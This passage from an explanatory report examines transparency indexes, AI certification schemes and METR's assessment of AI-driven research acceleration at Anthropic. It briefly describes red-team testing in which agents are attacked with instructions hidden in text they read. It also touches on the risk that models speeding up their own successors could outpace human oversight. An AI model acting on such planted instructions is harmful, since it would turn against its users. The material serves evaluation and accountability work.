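$$t - c = \frac{t}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad t = 2c$$

If publishing costs 10 points, companies scoring below 20 stay silent. If it costs 30 points, companies scoring below 60 stay silent. Some of those are better than average, so buyers can no longer assume that a silent company is a bad one.

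Buyers have to notice the silence, too. Suppose half of them don't and go on assuming 50, the other half reason correctly, and the price reflects the average of the two guesses. Silence then pays for every company below the level $t$ at which

$$t = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{t}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot 50, \qquad \text{so} \qquad t \approx 33$$

The worst third of companies can stay silent indefinitely and charge more than their products are worth. Finally, buyers must be sure that the company has the information, because a company that never measured its chatbot's safety looks the same as one that measured it and withheld a bad result.

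### Promises to the White House

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to have people attack their models in search of flaws, to protect the models' weights from theft, to reward outsiders who report problems, and to publish reports on what their models can and can't do. The White House didn't set up a way to check whether the companies kept these promises.

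In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company has a programme to detect insider threats. They looked for answers in documents that each company had published by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. A company got a point only if these documents showed that it had kept that part of the commitment.

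OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points, and Apple came last with 13.3%. The average is 53% in the abstract of the preprint and 54% in the abstract that Wang and colleagues published with the conference version. Companies did worst on protecting their weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 got nothing. (The body of the paper gives 22.9%, but the individual scores fit 17%.)

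A company that scored zero here may still have protected its weights. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and publishing too much detail about security could help a thief. The question hardly applied to some companies, since anyone could download Meta's main model and a few other companies largely don't develop models. On watermarking, by contrast, companies that make no audio or image models got full marks for labelling AI-made sound and pictures, which helped raise the average for that commitment to 92%.

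Two people scored each company independently, and they agreed on only about three-quarters of the 480 decisions. Wang and colleagues blame the disagreement partly on vague promises. For example, the companies had committed "generally" to protecting children, but nobody had defined what that required. The researchers want future commitments to name a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They also suggest that companies report after six months on what they have done.

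### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The White House study borrowed its method from a larger project that scores the companies behind foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products are built. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) scores each company on 100 yes-or-no questions about its main model, covering what went into it (data, labour and computing power), the model itself, and how people use it. Rishi Bommasani and Kevin Klyman worked on both projects, so the two sets of scores aren't independent. Bommasani also led the study of pymetrics's applicants, and Klyman moved to Google in October 2025, after the team had settled that year's scores.

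| Edition | How the team got its information | Companies scored | Average | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Searched public documents, then let companies contest their scores | 10 | 37 | 12, 54 |
| May 2024 | Asked 19 companies for reports, and 14 agreed | 14 | 58 | 33, 85 |
| December 2025 | Asked 23 companies for reports, and 7 agreed; researched 6 others itself | 13 | 41 | 14, 95 |

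Much of the rise in scores in 2024 came from asking companies for information. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) report in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that companies released new information on an average of 16.6 questions, which was worth 14.2 points. Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed that training its model had emitted 207 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. But five companies, including Elon Musk's xAI, filed no report, and the team left them out of the 2024 scores, so they did not receive a low ranking for failing to report.

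The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) introduced 55 new questions, made several old ones stricter and kept only nine unchanged. It also scored six companies that hadn't filed reports. Those six averaged 25, while the seven that had filed averaged 54, not far below the 2024 average. The six companies in all three editions averaged 36, then 54, then 43.

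The decline is probably real, but its size means little. Some companies stopped publishing facts they had published a year earlier. OpenAI named Microsoft as its provider of computing power in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, stopped giving the size of its training data. Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, and its score fell from 60 to 31. IBM's score rose from 64 to 95, the highest in any edition.

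The share of companies that agreed to file a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Adobe, Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined in 2025. One company told the team it didn't see itself as an AI developer, and another said it was too busy.

It isn't clear that a low score makes a company more open. In 2024 the team compared companies it had scored before with companies new to the index, a comparison similar to Raji and Buolamwini's for face recognition. The new companies averaged 57.5, only about a point lower than the others. Every company in the comparison had volunteered a report, so the result is weak evidence about companies that hadn't.

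### What companies leave out

Companies publish least about their training data. In 2025 they scored an average of 15% on its basic properties, such as its size and languages, and eight of the 13 scored zero. They averaged 25% on how much people use their models and for what, 26% on computing power, and 29% on who uses the models and where the models end up. Ten companies disclosed none of the key facts about environmental impact. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data, which a buyer would want to know when judging a claim like Adobe's for Firefly.

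Companies were much more willing to publish good news. Twelve of the 13 published tests of their model's abilities, but only four published the results of pre-release risk tests when the model came out. No company disclosed how much its ability-test questions overlapped with its training data, although a model that has already seen the questions will look more capable than it is. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) likewise notes that developers of frontier models rarely report results on tests of responsible AI.

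Unravelling would have led companies to publish all of this, and the conditions in the worked example help explain why it hasn't. Publishing is often expensive, and writing the document is the smallest part of the cost. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one copyright lawsuit, and a company that lists its training data may help others sue it. Google told the team that figures on computing power, combined with other details, could expose trade secrets and help attackers. Anthropic responded to 27 of the 100 questions by saying that the information was proprietary.

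These are reasonable concerns, but they mean that buyers can't tell whether a company that withholds information is hiding misconduct. A company might keep a properly licensed dataset secret so that rivals can't copy its methods, but a company that trained on pirated books can give the same reason.

IBM's example suggests that some of the drawbacks of disclosure are exaggerated. It answered all 34 questions about what went into its model and put the cost of building it at about $10 million. But the model was fairly small, and competitors at the frontier presumably had little to learn from it. Wan and colleagues found that the companies whose models are thought to use the most computing power were the most secretive about how much they used.

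Companies also seem to disclose more when their customers notice what is missing. The three highest scorers in 2025, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which have lawyers and purchasing departments to ask about undisclosed information. Some companies told the 2024 team that they had taken part because customers wanted to know how transparent their products were. Midjourney, which sells image generation mostly to individuals, scored 14. But Amazon also counts as a business seller, and it scored only 39. Some business customers also get information privately, which doesn't help anyone else.

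Sometimes the company doesn't know. For example, a developer that rents its computers may have to ask the cloud provider how much electricity they used. Since 2025, the index has given the point to a company that says it lacks the information and names who has it.

### Published, true and good

Suppose a company publishes that it pays the people who label its training data $15 an hour. It has published something, so it can earn a point. Whether the statement is true is a separate matter, as the workers may be getting $5. Even if it is true, $15 might be generous in one country and miserly in another. A company that openly admitted to paying $2 could earn the same point, and one that paid $40 and told nobody would earn nothing. (In 2024, among the companies that said they used outside workers for this, only Stability AI disclosed their wages.)

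The scorers mostly accept companies' statements without checking them. IntelliVision claimed to have trained its software on millions of faces. On an index like this, giving that figure would have looked more transparent than giving none, even if it was false, as the FTC alleged. A false public statement carries some legal risk, but only if a regulator compares it with the company's records.

A few of the questions do help outsiders check whether a company's claims are true, because they ask whether it has released the code and prompts needed to repeat its tests. In 2025 only IBM and AI21 Labs had done this for tests of abilities, and only IBM for tests of risks. No company had done it for tests of its safeguards. IBM reported a score of 0.81 for how well one of its models avoided leaking personal information, where higher is better. Anyone with the skills can rerun such a test to check the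 score. The index doesn't set a pass mark for deciding whether 0.81 is good enough, just as New York City's hiring law sets none for impact ratios.

The White House scores come a little closer to judging conduct, because the companies had promised to do particular things. But Wang and colleagues gave credit for a step in the right direction even if the company was also doing something that pointed the other way. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child-protection organisations, although the researchers note that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. (The same encryption is the basis of WhatsApp's privacy claim, so even people who agree on the facts may disagree about whether Meta's conduct is good.)

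A company can also score badly while behaving well. Apple came last on the White House commitments a few months after it had opened its server software to researchers, and only one of the 30 questions was specifically about advancing privacy. Some of the 11 companies that scored zero for protecting their weights probably did protect them but hadn't said so publicly. A year later, eight of the 13 companies in the transparency index described how they protect their weights, and Wan and colleagues say that the index prompted some of these disclosures. The two lists of companies differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but it seems unlikely that all eight had only just started protecting their most valuable property.

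EleutherAI, a research group that builds open language models, made this complaint at length soon after the first edition appeared. Its example was BLOOM-Z, which a research collaboration had built in public, with open weights and extensive documentation. BLOOM-Z scored 53 points on the index, only five more than GPT-4, even though OpenAI had published almost no technical information about GPT-4. EleutherAI rescored BLOOM-Z at 85. It found that some facts the index had marked as missing were in a paper linked from the model's documentation. It also counted more than ten questions that made no sense for a free research model, such as what share of its applications belonged to each industry. Hugging Face, which hosts BLOOM-Z, can't know this without spying on the people who download it. The critics had ties to BLOOM-Z and disclosed them, but their examples are specific enough for readers to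 check.

EleutherAI also argued that the index gave too little weight to what researchers most need. By EleutherAI's count, open weights and open training data were together worth three points out of 100, and a company could score higher by hiring people to write documents that covered every question without revealing much.

The people who run the index concede much of this. "Transparency does not equate to responsibility", they wrote in the first edition, warning that companies might game the index or use transparency to deflect harder questions. Bommasani and colleagues admit that the early scoring was generous and that they usually rounded half-points up. They also let each company choose which model to have scored, and could not confirm that it was the most important one. In 2024, Microsoft chose Phi-2, a small open model.

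The team has fixed some of the problems. Asking companies for reports makes the team less likely to overlook a document, although this doesn't help with companies that refuse. For those, the team added an AI agent to its own search in 2025. On average, the agent found additional information on 13 questions per company and missed what people had found on eight, which suggests that EleutherAI was right to worry about searches done by people alone. The team also stopped giving points for empty answers, such as listing "text generation" among a language model's abilities. But it still scores every question yes or no, even though several companies asked for a "not applicable" option in 2024.

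EleutherAI predicted that large companies would win by hiring people to write documents, and this has turned out half right. In 2025, two start-ups, Writer and AI21 Labs, comfortably beat Google, Amazon and Meta. But effort does raise scores. After the team sent out draft scores that year, companies could clarify or add to their answers, which raised the average score by almost ten points. AI21 Labs gained 19 points for a model it had already released.

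## Certificates and labels for AI products

Buyers who see a transparency score must still work out whether the company's statements are true and its product is good enough. With a certificate, someone else does that work. The organization that runs the scheme publishes a standard, which lists the requirements. A company applies, chooses which product or department it wants certified, and pays. An assessor compares the company's evidence with the requirements. If the company passes, the certifier grants a mark that customers can rely on without seeing the evidence. The mark expires after a set time unless the company renews it, and the certifier can withdraw it sooner. Organic food labels work the same way.

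Three of the schemes for AI certify quite different things:

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | Fairly Trained | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the certificate covers | How a company manages AI | Where a generative model's training data came from | A particular AI agent and the controls around it |
| Main evidence | Policies, records, interviews with staff | The applicant's written answers | Documents, plus simulated attacks on the agent |
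| Who pays | The applicant | The applicant: $650 to $6,500 in the first year | The applicant: no list price |
| What the public sees | Usually a certificate that states its scope | The requirements and a list of holders | The requirements and, for some agents, a registry entry |
| Rechecks | Usually yearly | Yearly | Yearly, with tests every quarter |

### ISO/IEC 42001: a certificate for the company

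ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI. According to Sigman (2026) in *What is AIUC-1?*, it covers an organisation's policies, governance structures and management processes. Sigman works for Schellman, an audit firm that sells certification to both ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1. Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI, likewise points out in *AIUC-1 Explained* that ISO/IEC 42001 certifies a process and involves no technical testing of a product.

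A buyer can easily mistake an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which covers how a company manages AI, for evidence that a product has been tested for bias. For example, a bank might want a chatbot to answer questions about loans, and a vendor might display its certificate under the heading "Responsible AI". The bank's purchasing officer might then tick the box for "independently checked for bias" on a purchasing form.

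The vendor had tested the chatbot for bias. It sent 1,000 questions twice, once signed with a man's name and once with a woman's. The chatbot encouraged the men to apply 620 times and the women 480 times. An engineer recorded the result, a manager rated the risk as medium and scheduled a fix for the following year, and a committee reviewed the decision on time. A strict auditor might object to the delay, but another could reasonably conclude that the vendor had a procedure and followed it. The certificate would then be valid, even though the bank would have bought a chatbot with an impact ratio of 0.77 for women, below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule.

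The officer was wrong to treat the certificate as the test result, but it still has some value. A vendor with no management system might never have run the test, whereas this vendor has a result that the bank could ask to see.

"ISO 42001 certified" can also describe a person. PECB, which certifies professionals, awards titles such as "PECB Certified ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor". A vendor that employs someone with this title hasn't necessarily had its own management system audited.

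ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for certifiers themselves, adding to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems. It is meant to support "competence, consistency and reliability" among the bodies that audit and certify against ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO/IEC, 2025). *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025), from the British standards body BSI, links the need for competence criteria to the newness of the market. Accreditation began slightly before the standard was published. The American accreditation body, ANAB, accredited its first ISO/IEC 42001 certifier in September 2024, according to Sensiba, an audit firm that was itself accredited the following May. ISO/IEC 42006 should make certifiers more alike, but it doesn't change what they certify, so it wouldn't have helped the bank.

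### Fairly Trained: a certificate for the training data

Fairly Trained, a non-profit that started in January 2024, certifies something much closer to Adobe's claim about Firefly. Fairly Trained's *Licensed Model Certification* requires all of a model's training data to come from one of four sources:

- material that someone with the necessary rights supplied under a contract for use in training
- material under a suitable open licence
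- material in the public domain worldwide
- material that the developer fully owns

Fairly Trained refuses to certify models that rely on "fair use", the exception in American copyright law that developers cite when they train on copyrighted work without permission. It also requires any model that generated training data to meet the same requirements. That rule would probably have excluded the Midjourney images in Firefly's training set, which Adobe's phrase "licensed content" covered.

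A model can receive the mark even if the artists whose work it was trained on did not agree to AI training themselves. A licence from a stock library or record label counts as consent, even if the photographer or musician signed with that library or label long before anyone trained AI on such work. The mark may also cover only part of a product. An image generator might combine three models trained on different data, as Fairly Trained's *Updating our individual model certification* explains, and a company can have just one of them certified.

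Fairly Trained bases its certification on fairly thin evidence. Applicants answer a list of questions in writing, according to the founder in Scientific American's *This Computer Scientist Seeks a Future Where AI Development Values Copyright*, and Fairly Trained may ask for more information. Applicants must have a "robust" process for checking suppliers' rights and for recording what went into each model, but the published procedure doesn't include inspecting the training files. A company that lied consistently could probably pass. Research on certification in other industries, discussed at the start, recommends that assessors gather their own evidence for this reason.

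Fairly Trained's fees wouldn't pay for much investigation. A company with revenue above $10 million pays $500 to apply and $6,000 a year once certified, while a very small one pays $150 to apply and $500 a year. The pymetrics audit cost about 16 times the larger company's first-year fees. Fairly Trained also has a financial incentive to accept applicants, since it earns $6,500 in the first year from a large company it certifies and $500 from one it rejects. A non-profit whose reputation depends on rejecting some applicants may well resist that incentive, but its published list includes only the companies it certified, so readers can't see how many it rejected.

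Nine companies had Fairly Trained's certificate at launch, and Fairly Trained announced five more in March 2024, for a total of 14. In December 2025 its list of certified companies and models had 13 names, so at least one holder had left. The list doesn't show whether Fairly Trained withdrew the certificate or the company stopped paying or closed. All but one of the 13 work in music or other audio, and none is a frontier AI company.

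### AIUC-1: a certificate for an AI agent

An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as issuing refunds or changing records, as well as answering questions. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that launched publicly in July 2025, wrote the AIUC-1 standard for these systems. The standard has more than 50 requirements under six headings: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society.

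The process usually takes four to eight weeks, according to Sigman. AIUC first looks for gaps in the applicant's policies and safeguards and helps close them. It then attacks the agent, for example by hiding instructions in text the agent will read, and checks for leaked data, invented facts and harmful output. Finally, an audit firm examines the evidence. When Schellman (2026) became the first authorised auditor, it said it would collect evidence and write reports while AIUC ran the tests and issued the certificates.

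Running these tests checks an ethics claim much more directly than reading the company's policies does, but the number of tests can be misleading. Mindgard says that AIUC's library of more than 5,000 scenarios includes many variations on the same attacks, and variations provide less evidence than independent trials. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) announced that one of its products, aIQ Capture, had gone through more than 900 tests. Even if all 900 were independent and the product passed every one, the upper limit on its failure rate would be about 0.3%, using the rule of dividing three by the number of trials. If the tests covered nine kinds of failure equally, the limit for each kind would be 3%. These rates would apply only to AIUC's attacks, which may be harder or easier than what real users do.

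It isn't clear whether AIUC-1 covers bias. Mindgard lists biased decisions under "society", but Sigman, whose firm does the audits, says that heading covers cyberattacks, misuse and threats to national security. Tests for harmful output might catch some bias. A buyer who cares about bias would have to ask which tests AIUC ran.

The public often can't find out how a certified AI product performed in tests or which version was tested. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, keeps a registry of technology providers. One of them is Alpharun, which sells an AI system that coaches sales staff. The AIUC-1 entry in the Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* (2025) includes a general description of AIUC-1 and a date, but no test results and no version of the agent. The date, 21 July 2025, is doubtful because it is the day Alpharun joined the registry, almost a year before the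 Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced that providers could add AIUC-1 marks to their entries.

### AIUC's several roles

AIUC writes the standard, approves the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, by Zeltser, a security executive who teaches at the SANS Institute, compares this arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings turned out too generous. AIUC's founders reply that careless certification would cost them money, because losses on certified agents would hit their insurance business. One of them, Kvist, told Fortune (2025) that agents that pass could get better insurance terms, as cars with airbags do.

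The founders' reply is partly right. Mindgard reports that AIUC isn't a licensed insurer. A partner issues the policies and pays the claims, while AIUC earns commission, which may depend partly on losses. So AIUC has something to lose from a bad certificate, but less than an insurer that pays the claims itself. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for requiring AI developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers risk their own money on their assessments. But any insurer cares mainly about harms that lead to claims, and a chatbot that is slightly less helpful to women may never lead to one.

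The help with closing gaps seems harder to defend. In Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, the head of Schellman writes that an evaluator's objectivity "deserves scrutiny" if the same firm helped design the controls it is evaluating. AIUC's first two steps, as Schellman's own employee describes them, come close to this. Schellman says that it acts only as an assessor and never as a consultant, which is a partial answer, since Schellman examines the evidence independently but AIUC tests the agent it has just helped to fix. (Schellman's announcement also promised applicants "certification guidance", although this may mean no more than explaining the process.)

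In October 2026 AIUC and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) announced a joint service that they call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI agents (Bramwell 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, the accountants' standard examination of technology suppliers. The service is still a pilot, and the Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027.

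A SOC 2 report covers a supplier's controls over security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy, as accountants explained in comments to California's privacy regulator, the CPPA. The list doesn't include fairness. Sensiba's *AI Accuracy* says that SOC reports don't validate a model's logic or bias. Sensiba sells a separate check of AI accuracy, so it gains if buyers find SOC 2 insufficient, but the list of topics supports its claim. The AICPA has proposed new criteria, and KPMG expects them to cover AI. Until then, a vendor could hold both an AIUC-1 certificate and a SOC 2 report without anyone outside the company having measured whether its agent treats men and women alike.

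### When a mark helps a buyer

A certificate is quick to read. A purchasing department comparing forty vendors can't study forty sets of test results, and many small buyers couldn't interpret even one. A shared standard also saves each vendor from answering a different questionnaire for every customer. The hotel-review experiment described at the start is some evidence that people use simple signals of quality, though an accuracy score is more informative than a certificate that is the same for every successful applicant.

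Fairly Trained's mark is useful because it covers one thing, whereas a broad certificate would be vaguer and harder to test. A narrow certificate becomes a problem when sellers describe it more broadly than the standard does. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* tells potential customers that the certificate helps to show that their agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough for real-world enterprise deployment". Whether an agent is reliable enough depends on the deployment, and one that is reliable enough to summarise meetings may not be reliable enough to approve refunds. KPMG announced that it was the first of the four largest accounting firms "to achieve AIUC-1 certification", and did not name the single product that AIUC had certified until the next sentence. In an announcement by Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI software to auditors, Desai praised the company's testing as some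 of the most rigorous her firm had seen. An auditor's praise in a client's publicity makes a limited finding sound like an endorsement, a risk that Desai warned about six months later.

Zeltser points out that the standard does not define "agent", so vendors can choose what they submit. He advises buyers to find out exactly which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. This is good advice, but following it takes up some of the time the certificate saved.

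Applicants can also look for a lenient certifier. Suppose half of all applicants deserve a certificate, and every certifier passes 90% of the deserving and 10% of the undeserving. If each company applies once, 90% of certificate holders deserve it. Now suppose that companies that fail can try two more certifiers, whose mistakes are independent. Almost all of the deserving eventually pass, but so do $1 - 0.9^3 = 27.1\%$ of the undeserving, and the share of holders who deserve the certificate falls to

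$$\frac{0.999}{0.999 + 0.271} \approx 79\%$$

No certifier in this example is dishonest or unusually lenient. Real certifiers probably make some of the same mistakes as each other, which would reduce the effect. But applicants can learn from a refusal and improve their paperwork without improving the product.

Vendors can most easily shop for a lenient certifier under ISO/IEC 42001, which has many competing certifiers. ISO/IEC 42006 can reduce this problem by making those certifiers more consistent. Fairly Trained is the only certifier that issues its mark. Under AIUC-1, the vendor picks the auditor, but AIUC runs the tests for everyone, so a lenient auditor can help only with the documents. Certifiers could reduce the problem further by publishing refusals and withdrawals, with reasons, so that buyers could see whether a vendor had failed before it passed.

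Finally, a product can change after it earns the mark. If a vendor replaces its model at a random point in the year, the new version carries the old mark for an average of six months before a yearly check. AIUC's quarterly tests cut this to about six weeks, which is an advantage for agents, since many run on another company's model and can change when that company updates it. But Zeltser notes that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, and he suggests asking for the latest quarterly results. Mindgard found no published procedure for what happens after a failed quarterly test, so a buyer can't know how long a vendor may keep displaying the mark. AIUC also revises the standard every quarter, so two agents with the same mark may have passed different tests. The January 2026 revision changed dozens of requirements.

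Certifiers could solve part of this by printing the version, the date and the edition of the standard on the mark. They could also add the model's fingerprint, as in the signed audits that researchers ran on sealed hardware, so that a customer's software could check whether its answers came from the certified model.

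## Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

AIUC-1's testers attack a finished agent. They can't see what its developer does with unreleased models, and some of the most important safety claims by frontier AI companies, the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, are about that work. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Nobody could check that figure by chatting with Claude. The figure matters for safety because models that do much of the work of building their successors might improve faster than people can find and fix their faults.

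That same month, a small team from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, began an assessment inside Anthropic. In November, METR published a review of the claim, along with its own estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. The assessment is the fullest test so far of what outsiders can learn from deep access to a frontier AI company and how much of it they can tell the public.

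### What METR could see and publish

METR worked at Anthropic for just over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). With the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, that comes to roughly 140 working days, slightly more than NCC Group spent on WhatsApp's AI summaries. The main terms were:

| Term | Arrangement |
|---|---|
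| Dates | 12 August to 29 October 2026 |
| Staff | About two and a half full-time people |
| Interviews | About 15, with Anthropic employees |
| Data | Test scores for released and unreleased models, training records, computing power, staffing, employee surveys, forecasts |
| Payment | No fee, but free use of Anthropic's models |
| Conclusions | METR alone decided them |
| Redaction | Anthropic could remove any non-public information |
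| Disclosure | METR could say that Anthropic had done so, and whether its findings depended on what was missing |

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR calling this access unprecedented. However, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests, although METR got more than it had expected. The team worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves. One of the most useful facts it got was when each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees. Outsiders who watch only product launches don't know that a model exists or that the company has been using it for months.

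METR's own pages confirm the terms on money and publication. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens, the units in which these companies sell use of their models. It used most of Anthropic's tokens to analyse data. The rights to redact and to disclose redactions appear at the top of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

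Anthropic also had a say in what METR examined. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped this check midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR disclosed this, so readers know the question is still open, but nobody outside Anthropic can yet confirm what it says about the share of computing power it devotes to safety.

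While the assessment was under way, Anthropic announced a longer-lasting arrangement. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised in September to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and in October the company began giving it to METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six got company equipment and a place to work. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto what they publish but can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

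Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety. Some of it could help malicious people, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are supposed to see the unpublished information and publicly share "evidence and reasoned conclusions". METR's November reports show how much evidence reached the public.

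### The claim about a factor of 2

The figure of 2 matters because of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing the risks of more powerful models. The July 2026 edition has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". It has two conditions, according to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic must observe or expect its models' overall abilities to be improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the automation of research is the cause, as opposed to more computing power or other inputs. (Cotra works at METR but neither took part in the assessment nor saw the unredacted report.)

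In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code that went into its production software. It said AI had made research significantly faster, but it didn't yet believe AI had doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic was less certain. The company's central estimate was just under 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. Brinsa reports that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

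On this evidence the public claim wasn't false, since both 1.97 and the company's best guess were below 2. But 1.97 is only 1.5% below 2, and nobody can measure the pace of research that precisely. The public version would have led readers to think that Anthropic was still below a factor of 2, when the private version suggested that it might already be above. Adobe's description of Firefly's training pictures as licensed misled customers in a similar way, but in Anthropic's case an evaluator had both versions and was free to compare them in public.

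In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low. METR also thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two findings are compatible because an early warning is useful only if it comes before the danger.

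The review appeared on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date it covered. If Anthropic's models were improving at twice their old rate, they had by then made about as much progress as they would have made in 32 weeks at the old rate. In the same week, Anthropic filed its S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public, and wrote in it that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra interpreted METR's assessment to mean that Anthropic had already met it. Investors and regulators may want different answers about whether it had, so it isn't obvious which answer suited Anthropic.

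### METR's estimate of the pace

METR also made its own estimate. Most of the team concluded that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, where someone can state clearly what the model should do and grade the result. METR said it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

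The main public evidence is an index called AECI. It is Anthropic's version of a measure by the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose in the two periods:

$$\text{acceleration} = \frac{\text{points gained per year since October 2025}}{\text{points gained per year before October 2025}}$$

METR's main result is an acceleration of 1.9, which means the models made nearly two years' worth of progress at the earlier rate in one year. For example, the acceleration would be 1.9 if the index had been rising by 10 points a year and then rose by 19 in a year.

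METR gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for this figure, but the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or how to model task difficulty. Under other reasonable assumptions about difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from other companies, it got 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

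The baseline also matters. METR warned that Anthropic may have had a slow stretch before late 2025, and Anthropic's threshold compares the current pace with the fastest sustained period, not the average. Suppose the index rose by an average of 10 points a year over the earlier period, but by 12 a year in its fastest sustained stretch. A current pace of 19 would be 1.9 times the average but only about 1.6 times the fastest stretch, well short of the threshold.

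METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration. Its tentative guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026, although other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. This guess shows why the wording of the August claim matters. If the old pace is 1, the new pace is 2 and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, then the pace without AI would be 1.2. AI would be making research faster by a factor of

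$$\frac{2}{1.2} \approx 1.67$$

So a company could truthfully say that AI hadn't yet doubled the speed of its research, even though, on the same figures, the total pace had doubled and AI was the main cause. This assumes that the causes add up, which they may not. Nobody can tell whether a company has reached "a factor of 2" until someone specifies which two things the company is comparing.

Other numbers from inside Anthropic sound much more dramatic because they concern individual employees' speed. In informal Slack polls, where staff voted with emoji, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon instead of two days may still have to wait for a training run, and ten quick experiments may produce nothing useful.

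Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate something similar from public data. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021 to 2024. Kwa assumed that the code was as good and as concise as before and tried several standard economic models. In all of them, coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree, and output per researcher is not the same as the pace of progress. But anyone can redo Kwa's calculation or reject its assumptions, which isn't true of METR's main estimate.

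### What Anthropic redacted

METR said it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the redacted details were confidential and could help other AI developers speed up. METR reported this reason without endorsing it, and wrote that the public had to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal.

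The reason is plausible. A rival could use a list of what slows down Anthropic's research to decide what to fix first, and a company that worries about the speed of AI development has reason not to help others go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said that the details were also commercially sensitive. Both motives justify the same redactions, so a reader can't tell how much of the missing evidence Anthropic withheld for safety and how much to protect its lead over competitors.

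METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, METR couldn't discuss key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, or details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers could still judge the argument from AECI, including the alternative assumptions and the wide range of results they produced. They also knew which conclusions depended on missing evidence, and that METR's and Anthropic's researchers were both unsure how to interpret much of that evidence.

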